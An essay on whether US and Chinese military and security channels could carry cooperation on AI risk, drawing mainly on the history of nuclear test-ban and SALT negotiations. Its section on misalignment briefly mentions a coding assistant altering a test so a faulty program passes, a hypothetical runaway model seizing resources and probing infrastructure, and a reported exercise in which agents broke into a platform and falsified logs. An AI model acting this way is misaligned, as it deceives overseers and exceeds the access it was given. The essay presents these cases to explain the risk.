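# Military and security channels as a route to international cooperation on AI risk

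## The argument for working through military and security channels

Some researchers and officials worry about advanced artificial intelligence partly because its failures may spread beyond one country. A system that attacks computer networks or helps someone make a biological weapon could do damage far from where it was trained. The United States and China lead the field and are also military rivals. Each has reason to fear an accident on the other side but little reason to hold back alone.

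One proposal is that the two states should approach the problem through their military and security officials. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against each other, yet they signed treaties limiting those weapons and opened a hotline between their capitals for use in a crisis. Officers, weapons scientists and national security staff took part in much of this work, and some people who worry about AI think their successors could do something similar now.

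A state's security establishment consists of its armed forces, defence ministry, intelligence services, weapons laboratories and national security staff. A security channel is a means of communication with a rival state that these people run or mostly staff. The argument for using such channels seldom appears whole in one place, and its supporters tend to take some of the steps for granted. Written out, it has four premises:

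1. Security establishments made binding deals with rivals in the Cold War.
2. Comparable channels exist between today's AI powers, or those powers could build them.
3. Officials could put AI risk on the agenda of these channels, including misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend).
4. What the officials agreed would constrain the AI systems that matter.

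All four have to hold. A hotline does not help if nobody answers it, and one that works well but is used only to report stray drones would not address the most capable civilian models.

The word "deals" covers both arms control and confidence-building measures. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on their testing, deployment or use, between states that remain rivals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, is a standard example. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. States notify each other of certain activities, or agree rules of conduct, to make accidents and misreadings less likely. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, writing that confidence-building measures work through transparency and cooperation, whereas arms control works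 through limits and reductions.

### Who makes the case

Ruhl (2024) gives the clearest version of the argument in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. He manages a catastrophic-risk fund at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He starts from two US–Soviet agreements, one that set up a hotline in 1963 and one from 1971 that dealt with warnings about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Ruhl wants an equivalent for AI that would cover both military systems and civilian frontier models, meaning the most capable general systems of the day. It could also include a duty to tell the other side about major training runs. His best reason is that the two governments could agree on warnings without first settling their dispute over US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

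Donors who care about AI risk have funded some work on the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study whether states could agree on how to handle incidents involving autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examines possible rules for such incidents involving uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific. Writing for CNAS in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already pointed to historical precedents in US–Soviet agreements on missile defence and biological weapons and in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the two navies.

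Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, argues in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the US and Chinese militaries must talk directly. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the government, so China's foreign ministry cannot speak for it with authority. Allen was writing in 2022 to complain that the PLA had twice declined to discuss AI. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that governments could adapt existing hotlines, military contacts and missile-launch notifications sooner than they could negotiate a treaty.

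Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, also makes this case. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, he argues that Washington and Moscow kept up professional communications despite their hostility, and that Washington and Beijing should do the same in cyber, space and AI.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, come closest to calling for actual arms control. They say nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements when the stakes were very high. But they doubt its existing methods can handle AI, so they want AI researchers to help lead the technical work. They also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that confidence-building measures may have to do for now.

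Most of these proposals are for confidence-building measures, which leaves a gap in the argument for anyone who wants limits on dangerous systems. A promise to telephone after an accident doesn't restrict any AI system. Ruhl's clause on training runs goes further than most, but it would only require a state to announce what it was doing. Anyone who wants limits therefore has to assume that these modest steps will lead to stronger ones.

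### Misalignment and loss of control

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes alignment in everyday terms, as getting models to do what their users intend. Misalignment covers small failures as well as large ones. A coding assistant that changes a test so that a faulty program passes is misaligned in a minor way, because its user wanted a working program. The more serious worry is about systems capable enough to pursue an unintended aim for a long time and resist correction.

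People who discuss AI and security use "loss of control" in two senses. In discussions of frontier AI, it means that a highly capable general AI system acts outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily stop. In military discussions, it means that a weapon or command system acts in a way its operator did not intend, or faster than the operator can supervise.

Ruhl's article describes two scenarios, one involving military AI and the other frontier AI. In the first, one craft in an American autonomous swarm malfunctions or loses contact with the rest in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell the PLA that its behavior is unintended. In the second, a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced model, which begins to accumulate resources on stock markets and tries to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington,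 and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

The stray craft need not have any aims, since a broken radio link or a situation that its training data did not cover would be enough to send it astray. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) has this kind of failure in mind when it warns of military responses that "spiral out of control". Armed forces have long experience of equipment that malfunctions, but the runaway model may sit in a company's data centre with no officer in charge of it. A milder version of this has already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

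The two senses can apply to the same system. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms companies have formed partnerships with AI companies, so frontier models, along with their weaknesses, will probably become part of military tools. But a measure designed for one problem will usually do little about the other. For example, a rule that a human must approve each strike does not cover a model in a civilian laboratory.

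The shared vocabulary makes it easy to overestimate how far two governments agree. For instance, an article on China-US Focus urges both countries to prevent "technological and operational loss of control". The article is about the militarisation of AI and uses the phrase in the military sense, but out of context it might be read as concern about runaway AI.

### Who would do the talking

The security establishment in each country is split among several agencies, so neither country has a single body for its rival to negotiate with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps the agencies with a claim on frontier AI. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, does both offensive and defensive work in cyberspace. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested models from the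 AI company Anthropic in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models is outside the security establishment, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no regulatory power.

Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap" because the people who can evaluate a model and the agencies with power over it tend to be different. China has a similar problem. Its foreign ministry conducts international talks but cannot direct the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence, or the PLA, which follows AI through its own science and technology commission.

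These bodies also compete. Asia Society describes a bid by the White House cyber office to lead on frontier models, and it expects the NSA to insist on a major role. An agency that breaks into foreign networks will want different things from talks with Beijing than an agency that tests models for safety. An agreement with one part of a rival's government may therefore not bind the rest, and the choice of channel affects what each side can promise.

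The main kinds of channel are these:

- Leaders' envoys speak for a head of government and can cut across ministries. President Trump gave his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, authority over the trade negotiations from which the 2026 AI talks grew. As the example shows, an envoy need not come from the security establishment.
- Defence ministries discuss policy and crises. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of their Crisis Communications Working Group in October 2020. Zhou thought it unusual because the two sides talked about "crisis" and not just "accidents".
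- Operational commands deal with forces that run into each other. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to go over encounters at sea and in the air.
- Arms control diplomats negotiate limits. State Department negotiators worked out New START with Russia, a treaty that capped both countries' nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026.
- Intelligence services carry messages that governments would rather keep quiet. In November 2022 the director of the CIA, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn against the use of nuclear weapons. For the US–China talks on AI, Asia Society thinks the NSA an unlikely participant in the early rounds.
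- Track 1.5 talks bring officials and outside experts together, often with the officials attending in a private capacity. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, ran a long series of these with Chinese partners on nuclear strategy.
- Track 2 talks involve outside experts only. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on one between American and Chinese specialists in military AI, with a meeting in Thailand. The participants considered what would follow if an AI-enabled system destroyed something belonging to the other side. The victim would normally assume intent, and the attacker could not prove otherwise without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency.

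Talks between officials alone are called Track 1. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but its place on this list is unclear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies might run it, which would make it a civilian channel with a security purpose.

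### The case for other channels

Some critics accept the Cold War history but doubt that it applies to the US and China. The Stimson Center points out that Washington and Moscow reached their agreements during détente, when relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly balanced. US–China relations have been getting worse, and the two countries' arsenals are unequal. An article in War on the Rocks adds that American officials expect quick answers to hotline messages because Moscow treated such messages as urgent, but Beijing does not seem to do the same.

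Verification is a separate difficulty. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons given off by a Soviet missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that nobody can count algorithms as inspectors count missiles, or work out everything a given algorithm can do. Fujimoto and Benz, who are sympathetic to arms control, concede this. The objection seems to me too strong for anyone who wants limits to dismiss, but it is much weaker against a plan for exchanging warnings.

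MacCarthy and Schonander offer the main alternative, in which technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining. They fear that once safety becomes something to trade, each side will hold back sensible precautions until the other offers something in return. They see a better model in the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither country's policy depended on the other's. They credit the idea to Sheehan (2026), who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

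Advocates of technical talks also have a Cold War precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites US–Soviet cooperation on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. But weapons laboratories, which belong to the security establishment, did much of that work, so technical and security channels overlap more than either camp suggests.

The argument for involving companies is that they have the technical knowledge, since private firms build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, therefore argues in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that governments should consult the laboratories, academics and safety organisations before settling an agenda. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative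 Agreement, with added groups for technical officials and industry. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* goes much further, arguing that narrow deals between adversaries will not be enough. It calls for deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, on the ground that people who work together learn things about each other's projects that no inspection clause would reveal.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a different objection, that tying AI safety to national security may weaken the standards AI has to meet. It notes that the first risk analyses for nuclear systems gave societies accepted thresholds of risk that they still use to judge defence systems, but governments have agreed no such thresholds for AI.

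Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate the feasibility of talks on twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Thirteen people, mostly from one man's contacts, are too few to support firm conclusions.

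## Who supported and who blocked a nuclear test ban

Making an agreement involves at least three roles, which people who cite the Cold War in support of security channels treat as one. Someone has to propose the agreement and press for it. Others may be strong enough to veto it or demand concessions for letting it through. Someone also has to carry it out, by monitoring the other side and keeping their own forces within the rules. An air force whose generals tried to stop a treaty can still be excellent at monitoring it.

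The attempt to ban nuclear tests is a good case for distinguishing who starts an arms agreement, who sets its conditions and who carries it out, since American officials argued over a ban for four decades and the government has declassified many of their papers. Presidents, diplomats and White House science advisers started most of the efforts. The generals and the weapons laboratories mostly set the conditions for accepting a ban, and the armed forces later did much of the work of implementing what was agreed.

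The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of US documents from the National Security Archive (Burr and Montford, 2003). A US test in the Pacific in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected, and dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died. Protest spread, and the Soviet Union began calling for a test ban.

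President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but his government was divided. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built nuclear weapons. He sided with senior Pentagon officials who thought tests kept the United States ahead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more about losing allies.

### The Geneva experts and the earthquake data

Eisenhower's science advisers gave him a counterargument to the Pentagon's case against a ban. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would soon lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, though small underground tests would be hard to detect. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests.

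That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. They compared methods of detecting explosions by sampling the air for debris and by recording sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that 170 control posts could pick up explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) They left open who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt testing for a year, and negotiations on a treaty opened on 31 October.

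The weapons scientists disagreed. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore laboratory in California, argued that a cheater could muffle the tremors from an underground test, while Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory argued the opposite. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation later worked out how to muffle them by setting off the bomb in an enormous cavity, which for a 10-kiloton test would have to be about a million cubic metres. Several of Eisenhower's advisers thought nobody would dig one, but the theory proved sound. The American scientist Harold Brown reported that Soviet experts accepted it in private and denied it in public.

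The US Air Force caused the bigger upset. After American underground tests in autumn 1958, the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programmes decided that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. It also believed that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes. American negotiators passed this on in January 1959. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions, and Dulles feared that Moscow would see the attempt to do so as a breach of faith.

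The earthquake estimate was far too high. Soviet scientists said so, and some in the Air Force had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake. In the meantime, the estimate shaped US policy. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests looked impossible. Burr and Montford treat the estimate as an error rather than sabotage, but a military office had still changed the US negotiating position with figures that few people could check.

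### How many inspections?

A seismograph can record a tremor without showing whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it, so the Americans and British wanted teams to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over each visit. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that an agreed yearly number of visits would make a veto unnecessary, and the two sides then spent four years negotiating the number.

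The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size. If inspectors chose at random, a single illegal test would have a one in five chance of prompting a visit. For a series of five tests, the chance of at least one visit would be about two in three. But Brown thought a visit was very unlikely to find anything.

Officials also disagreed about how good a verification system had to be. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, would accept an imperfect one that made cheating risky. John McCone, who had taken over the AEC, was uneasy with that standard, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted near certainty.

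These were the yearly inspections on Soviet territory that each side was prepared to offer:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

According to a government history of the US arms control agency, released by the LBJ Library (2025), President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspection visits a year. That left the two sides two or three visits apart. Part of the trouble was a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, so he thought he had already made the concession and refused to add to it. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter backed him.

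Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough, since the two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work either. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to use inspections to bring in spies. In his memoirs he added that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. His suspicion of spying had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly because it would put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West.

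The Soviet military's role is harder to trace than the American military's, because most of Burr and Montford's evidence on Moscow comes from US records and from Khrushchev himself. They report that his military pressed him to break the moratorium, which he did on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced US weapons programme. That October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

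The Pentagon was on both sides of the test ban debate. It had funded Project Vela, a research programme which found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had estimated. According to a memorandum held by the Hoover Institution, the head of the arms control agency told senior officials that these findings gave some hope of changing the American position. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had argued for new tests in 1961, but by July 1962 he was advising Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in smaller weapons.

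The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not follow him. In April 1963 they argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States superior in every area of nuclear weapons technology. Better seismographs would not have resolved that objection, because a ban would have prevented the testing the Chiefs wanted even if nobody cheated.

### The limited treaty and the Chiefs' price

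The politicians avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been writing to each other in secret, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised warmly. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had offered much the same in earlier years. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, to Moscow, where he and the British envoy negotiated the text within days. The treaty included no inspections because other countries could detect the banned tests from outside.

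The weapons establishment had for years wanted a treaty that banned atmospheric tests but exempted underground ones. McCone urged Dulles to pursue one in January 1959, and Teller had sought a similar exemption before that. Dulles rejected McCone's plan as politically impossible, but it was the option left in 1963 after the attempt at a comprehensive ban failed.

Kennedy still had to win over the Chiefs, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and hostile testimony from them would probably have defeated it. His advisers had already hesitated to publish their draft of a comprehensive ban for fear of a public clash. On 9 July, after a larger meeting about Harriman's mission, Kennedy met privately with McNamara, Vice President Johnson and General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Chiefs. They discussed the Chiefs' opposition and the coming debate in Congress, according to the Acronym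 Institute's (2007) report on a tape of the conversation.

A week later the Chiefs put their view to McNamara in writing, in a document the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They called the limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and said only overriding nonmilitary reasons could justify it. They feared it would preserve a Soviet lead in weapons of 10 to 100 megatons and prevent tests of how well American missile silos would survive an attack. They also thought the Soviet Union could cheat on a small scale without leaving enough proof for Washington to withdraw. The CIA gave them some support on the largest weapons. Its *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) rated the Soviet Union ahead of the United States at very high yields and about equal between two and 10 megatons.

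By the time they sent that memorandum, Khrushchev and Harriman had settled the main question. On 12 August, a week after the signing, the Chiefs came out in favour of ratification, on four conditions known as the safeguards:

1. an aggressive programme of underground tests
2. continued support for the weapons laboratories, so that their work would keep advancing
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
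4. better means of monitoring nuclear activity abroad.

Carl Kaysen, an aide to Kennedy, later called this a "high price". The government had been preparing for part of it since February, when the AEC drew up plans to stay ready for new tests and so reassure the Chiefs and the laboratories. Keeping ships, aircraft and staff on hand for atmospheric tests that never took place cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993. The greater harm was to the ban itself, which supporters had hoped would slow the arms race, because the government had now promised the Chiefs to go on testing energetically underground.

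The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Its three original parties stopped atmospheric testing, which benefited public health. A 2001 US government study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. France and China refused to sign and went on to hold 50 and 23 atmospheric tests, respectively.

The United States carried out several hundred more tests underground before it stopped in 1992. The largest, in Alaska in 1971, tested a warhead for an anti-missile system and had a yield of just under five megatons (Burr, 2010, *The Test Ban Challenge*).

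The armed forces did much of the work of carrying out the treaty. The Air Force already ran the network for detecting foreign explosions, and officials planned to add satellites and new stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the southern hemisphere. This met the Chiefs' fourth condition and made the treaty safer for its supporters.

The military sometimes interpreted its treaty obligations loosely. The treaty forbade its parties to take part in other countries' atmospheric tests. The National Security Archive (2013) describes a Pentagon programme, codenamed NICE DOG, that observed French tests to learn about French capabilities and the effects of nuclear weapons. State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part, but Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, overruled them.

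### The laboratories and President Carter

A comprehensive ban made little progress under Presidents Johnson and Nixon. Pentagon officials opposed one in the Johnson years because it would hinder work on missiles carrying several warheads. When the arms control agency suggested banning only the larger underground tests, the AEC objected to that too. In 1974, Nixon did sign a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, largely because he wanted something to sign at a summit in Moscow.

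Jimmy Carter came to office in 1977 wanting a complete ban. By March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the defence secretary that they did not think one was in the national interest at that time, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, also wrote to Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman, and their letters are in the record of the 1977 U.S. Senate hearings.

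The talks with Moscow were going fairly well. In November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed to suspend "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers had wanted to keep for development projects. The Soviets also accepted a treaty with no end date. That month, in a paper released by the Department of Defense, the Chiefs asked the government to settle their concerns before substantive negotiations resumed.

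By then the argument in Washington had changed, as Kincade observed at the time in *Banning nuclear tests*. Opponents now argued less about whether the Soviet Union would cheat and more about whether American warheads would still work after years without a test. This greatly strengthened the laboratories' position, because few outsiders could contradict their directors about the condition of the weapons, while many could offer an opinion on Soviet cheating.

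At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, officials considered a test ban treaty of fixed length. The British, who were worried about their own stockpile, had suggested the idea. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records that everyone present except the Joint Chiefs of Staff could support such a treaty. General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, cited doubts about verification and the weapons laboratory directors' view that they could not vouch for the weapons without tests. He conceded that the directors had been talking about a permanent ban, not a fixed-length one.

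The Defense and Energy departments wanted the government to announce that it would resume testing when the treaty ran out. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who had advised the negotiators in Geneva, said this would help the laboratories keep their staff. It would also put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to extend the ban. The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department also asked to keep conducting explosions of three to five kilotons, which would have made the ban only partial.

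Carter decided on a five-year test ban in a directive of 20 May (Brzezinski 1978, in *Comprehensive Test Ban*). The Chiefs, the directors and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger protested that the White House had left them out. The complaint was strange coming from the Chiefs and the Energy Department, since both had people at the meeting on 2 May. Burr recounts that, by protesting, they got the term cut to three years and won permission for small nuclear experiments.

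Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Carter that experiments should yield no more than the equivalent of a few pounds of explosive, or slightly more, because the United States would not want countries without nuclear weapons to run larger ones. He suggested using computer simulation and closer quality checks to help maintain confidence in the warheads. Vance also opposed a proposal to continue testing until a network of seismic stations was ready, which some officials expected to take four years. A three-year ban that started only after a four-year delay would have had little appeal for other countries.

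In Los Alamos Science's *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, Agnew later recalled that he and Roger Batzel spent almost two hours with Carter at a meeting Schlesinger had arranged. "Roger and I turned Carter around", he said, and he believed this was why Carter never brought a test ban treaty forward.

The directors helped to shrink the treaty and delayed it when, as it turned out, little time was left, but they probably did not change Carter's mind about the goal. Months after the treaty was cut to three years, he still told his national security adviser that he was inclined to go ahead, and he wanted to conclude the ban together with the SALT II missile treaty. Brown and Schlesinger preferred to protect SALT II from a fight in the Senate, and relations with Moscow were getting worse. Herbert York, who negotiated on the ban for Carter, thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan finished it. *Ex-Presidents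 Join With Soviet Ambassador* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that Carter was calling for new talks that year.

### The 1999 vote

The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing by the end of 1992, but France and China held their last tests in 1996. Later that year all five signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests. Verification had improved much since Geneva. Burr and Montford report that by the early 2000s monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. The US Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed to approve it.

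The uniformed military was no longer the main obstacle. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in favour of ratification. Four former chairmen had endorsed the treaty the year before, including David Jones, who had spoken against a ban in 1978. The laboratories were more doubtful, and Burr calls their support "lukewarm" at best. Their directors, rather than the generals, bore the professional risk because they were being asked to certify warheads indefinitely without explosive tests.

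Party politics also mattered a great deal. Republican conservatives led by Senator Jesse Helms forced a vote before the Clinton administration had made a serious case for the treaty. The laboratories' doubts gave senators who already disliked the treaty a technical reason to reject it, though stronger backing from the laboratories might not have won enough votes to approve it.

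## Soldiers and defence ministries in the missile treaties

After the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union turned to the missiles and bombers that carried nuclear weapons. These talks are a closer precedent for a security channel, because generals from both countries sat on the delegations. The main agreements were these:

| Agreement | Signed | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | froze numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years |
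| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | allowed each country two sites for defence against missiles |
| SALT II | 1979 | set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers; never ratified |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 1991 | cut each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules |

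The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Much of the argument was about anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which give the other side a reason to build more missiles, and MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets.

### How Washington settled its position

Dozens of officials worked on the American negotiating positions, according to the OSD Historical Office, and every agency with a stake in the talks had its own SALT committee. Their disputes went to the Verification Panel, which Kissinger ran as national security adviser. The National Security Council then debated the options, and Nixon instructed the delegation.

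The Joint Chiefs of Staff took part at every stage. Lieutenant General Royal Allison of the Air Force represented them on the delegation. In an interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, he said he was a full delegate rather than an adviser to the Defense Department's representative. He had this status because the Chiefs' chairman had been a full voting member of the committee that first prepared for the talks. Allison presented positions that the Chiefs had collectively approved, though he had often proposed them himself.

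Nixon did not always follow the Chiefs' advice. In April 1970 they preferred the option that allowed each side 12 ABM sites and put no limits on MIRVs. It was the only one of four options that Nixon ruled out entirely, according to the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013). Congress would probably never have paid for 12 sites. Nixon told the delegation to open with a ban on MIRVs, verified by on-site inspection, and then to offer large reductions in missiles. Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse both, after which he could propose something more modest without being accused at home of not trying.

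The Soviet delegation proposed its own ban on MIRVs, without inspections, which would have forbidden production and deployment but allowed flight tests. That would have halted the American programme, which was further along, and let the Soviet one continue. The Chiefs opposed any limit on MIRVs. Allison said they saw no reliable way to verify one, and that the armed forces were counting on the extra warheads to cover their targets. The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs.

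Allison also kept the Chiefs from abandoning the main American proposal in the talks. In August 1970 the United States had suggested a ceiling of 1,900 missiles and bombers, with missile defences only around the two capitals or none at all. By January 1971 Admiral Thomas Moorer, who now chaired the Chiefs, wanted to withdraw the proposal, and some of his planners feared that American missiles would not survive in their silos. Allison told them that withdrawal would end the American negotiating effort, that people would accuse the military of sabotage, and that any replacement would probably be worse militarily. The Chiefs kept the proposal, with conditions, and Poole gives Allison nearly all the credit.

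### The Soviet military's hold on the facts

In Moscow, a Politburo commission known as the Big Five supervised the negotiations. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who took part in Soviet arms control decisions from 1969 to 1991, describe it in *The Big Five*. The commission included the heads of the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB, and the senior official responsible for the arms industry. A working group of officials from the same bodies, called the Five, prepared the negotiating positions.

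On paper the Soviet system looked much like the American one, but the defence ministry and General Staff controlled the information. In recollections published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant said that the military impressed on everyone else that it had all the knowledge. Foreign ministry officials had no education in military matters and learned what they could from friends, as a favour.

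Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation at SALT I. When he became confused at one session about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was larger, Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on his team, broke in to correct him. Ogarkov then asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues", according to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*.

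Allison found Ogarkov highly capable and thought him one of the most powerful people on the Soviet side, since he spoke for both the General Staff and the defence minister. The two men came to respect each other, though they never had an easy rapport. Ogarkov had hardly been abroad since 1945 and wanted to hear about Japan and America. Relations between more junior officers were less developed. When an American captain asked his Soviet counterpart what the Soviet forces called their own missiles, the man would not say. The captain asked how his friends knew what he was talking about, and he replied that they knew.

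This supports Gregory Allen's case for dealing directly with a rival's armed forces. Semenov could not tell the missiles apart, so he could not have negotiated limits on them. But Ogarkov's presence did not make the Soviet Union much more open, and he used his position partly to keep information from his own colleagues.

### Kissinger's back channel

The talks were deadlocked, with Moscow wanting to limit ABM systems first and leave missiles for later. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union also froze construction of new land-based missiles. Four months of secret exchanges followed. Neither the secretaries of state and defence nor Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, knew about them.

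Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, reconstruct the motives from Nixon's White House tapes. He and Kissinger were tired of leaks and thought advocates of compromise would give too much away. Nixon also wanted the credit for himself, and often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the test ban. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the Defense Department's delegate Paul Nitze, is harsher. It argues that the details did not matter to Nixon and Kissinger so long as they had a deal before the 1972 election campaign.

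The secret talks soon caused confusion in the official ones. In May 1971 Semenov took Smith on a boat trip and, over five hours, described what sounded like Kissinger's own proposal. Smith took it for a new Soviet offer. In a transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complains to Dobrynin that he could not correct Smith without revealing their private talks. Dobrynin insisted that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of these talks either. Allison assumed that the Soviet delegates knew everything, and resented having to negotiate with them while being kept in ignorance himself.

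Kissinger told Smith about the breakthrough on 19 May, the day before Nixon announced it. Smith said he cared about the product, not the process, but he found the drafting imprecise. His record of the meeting is in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

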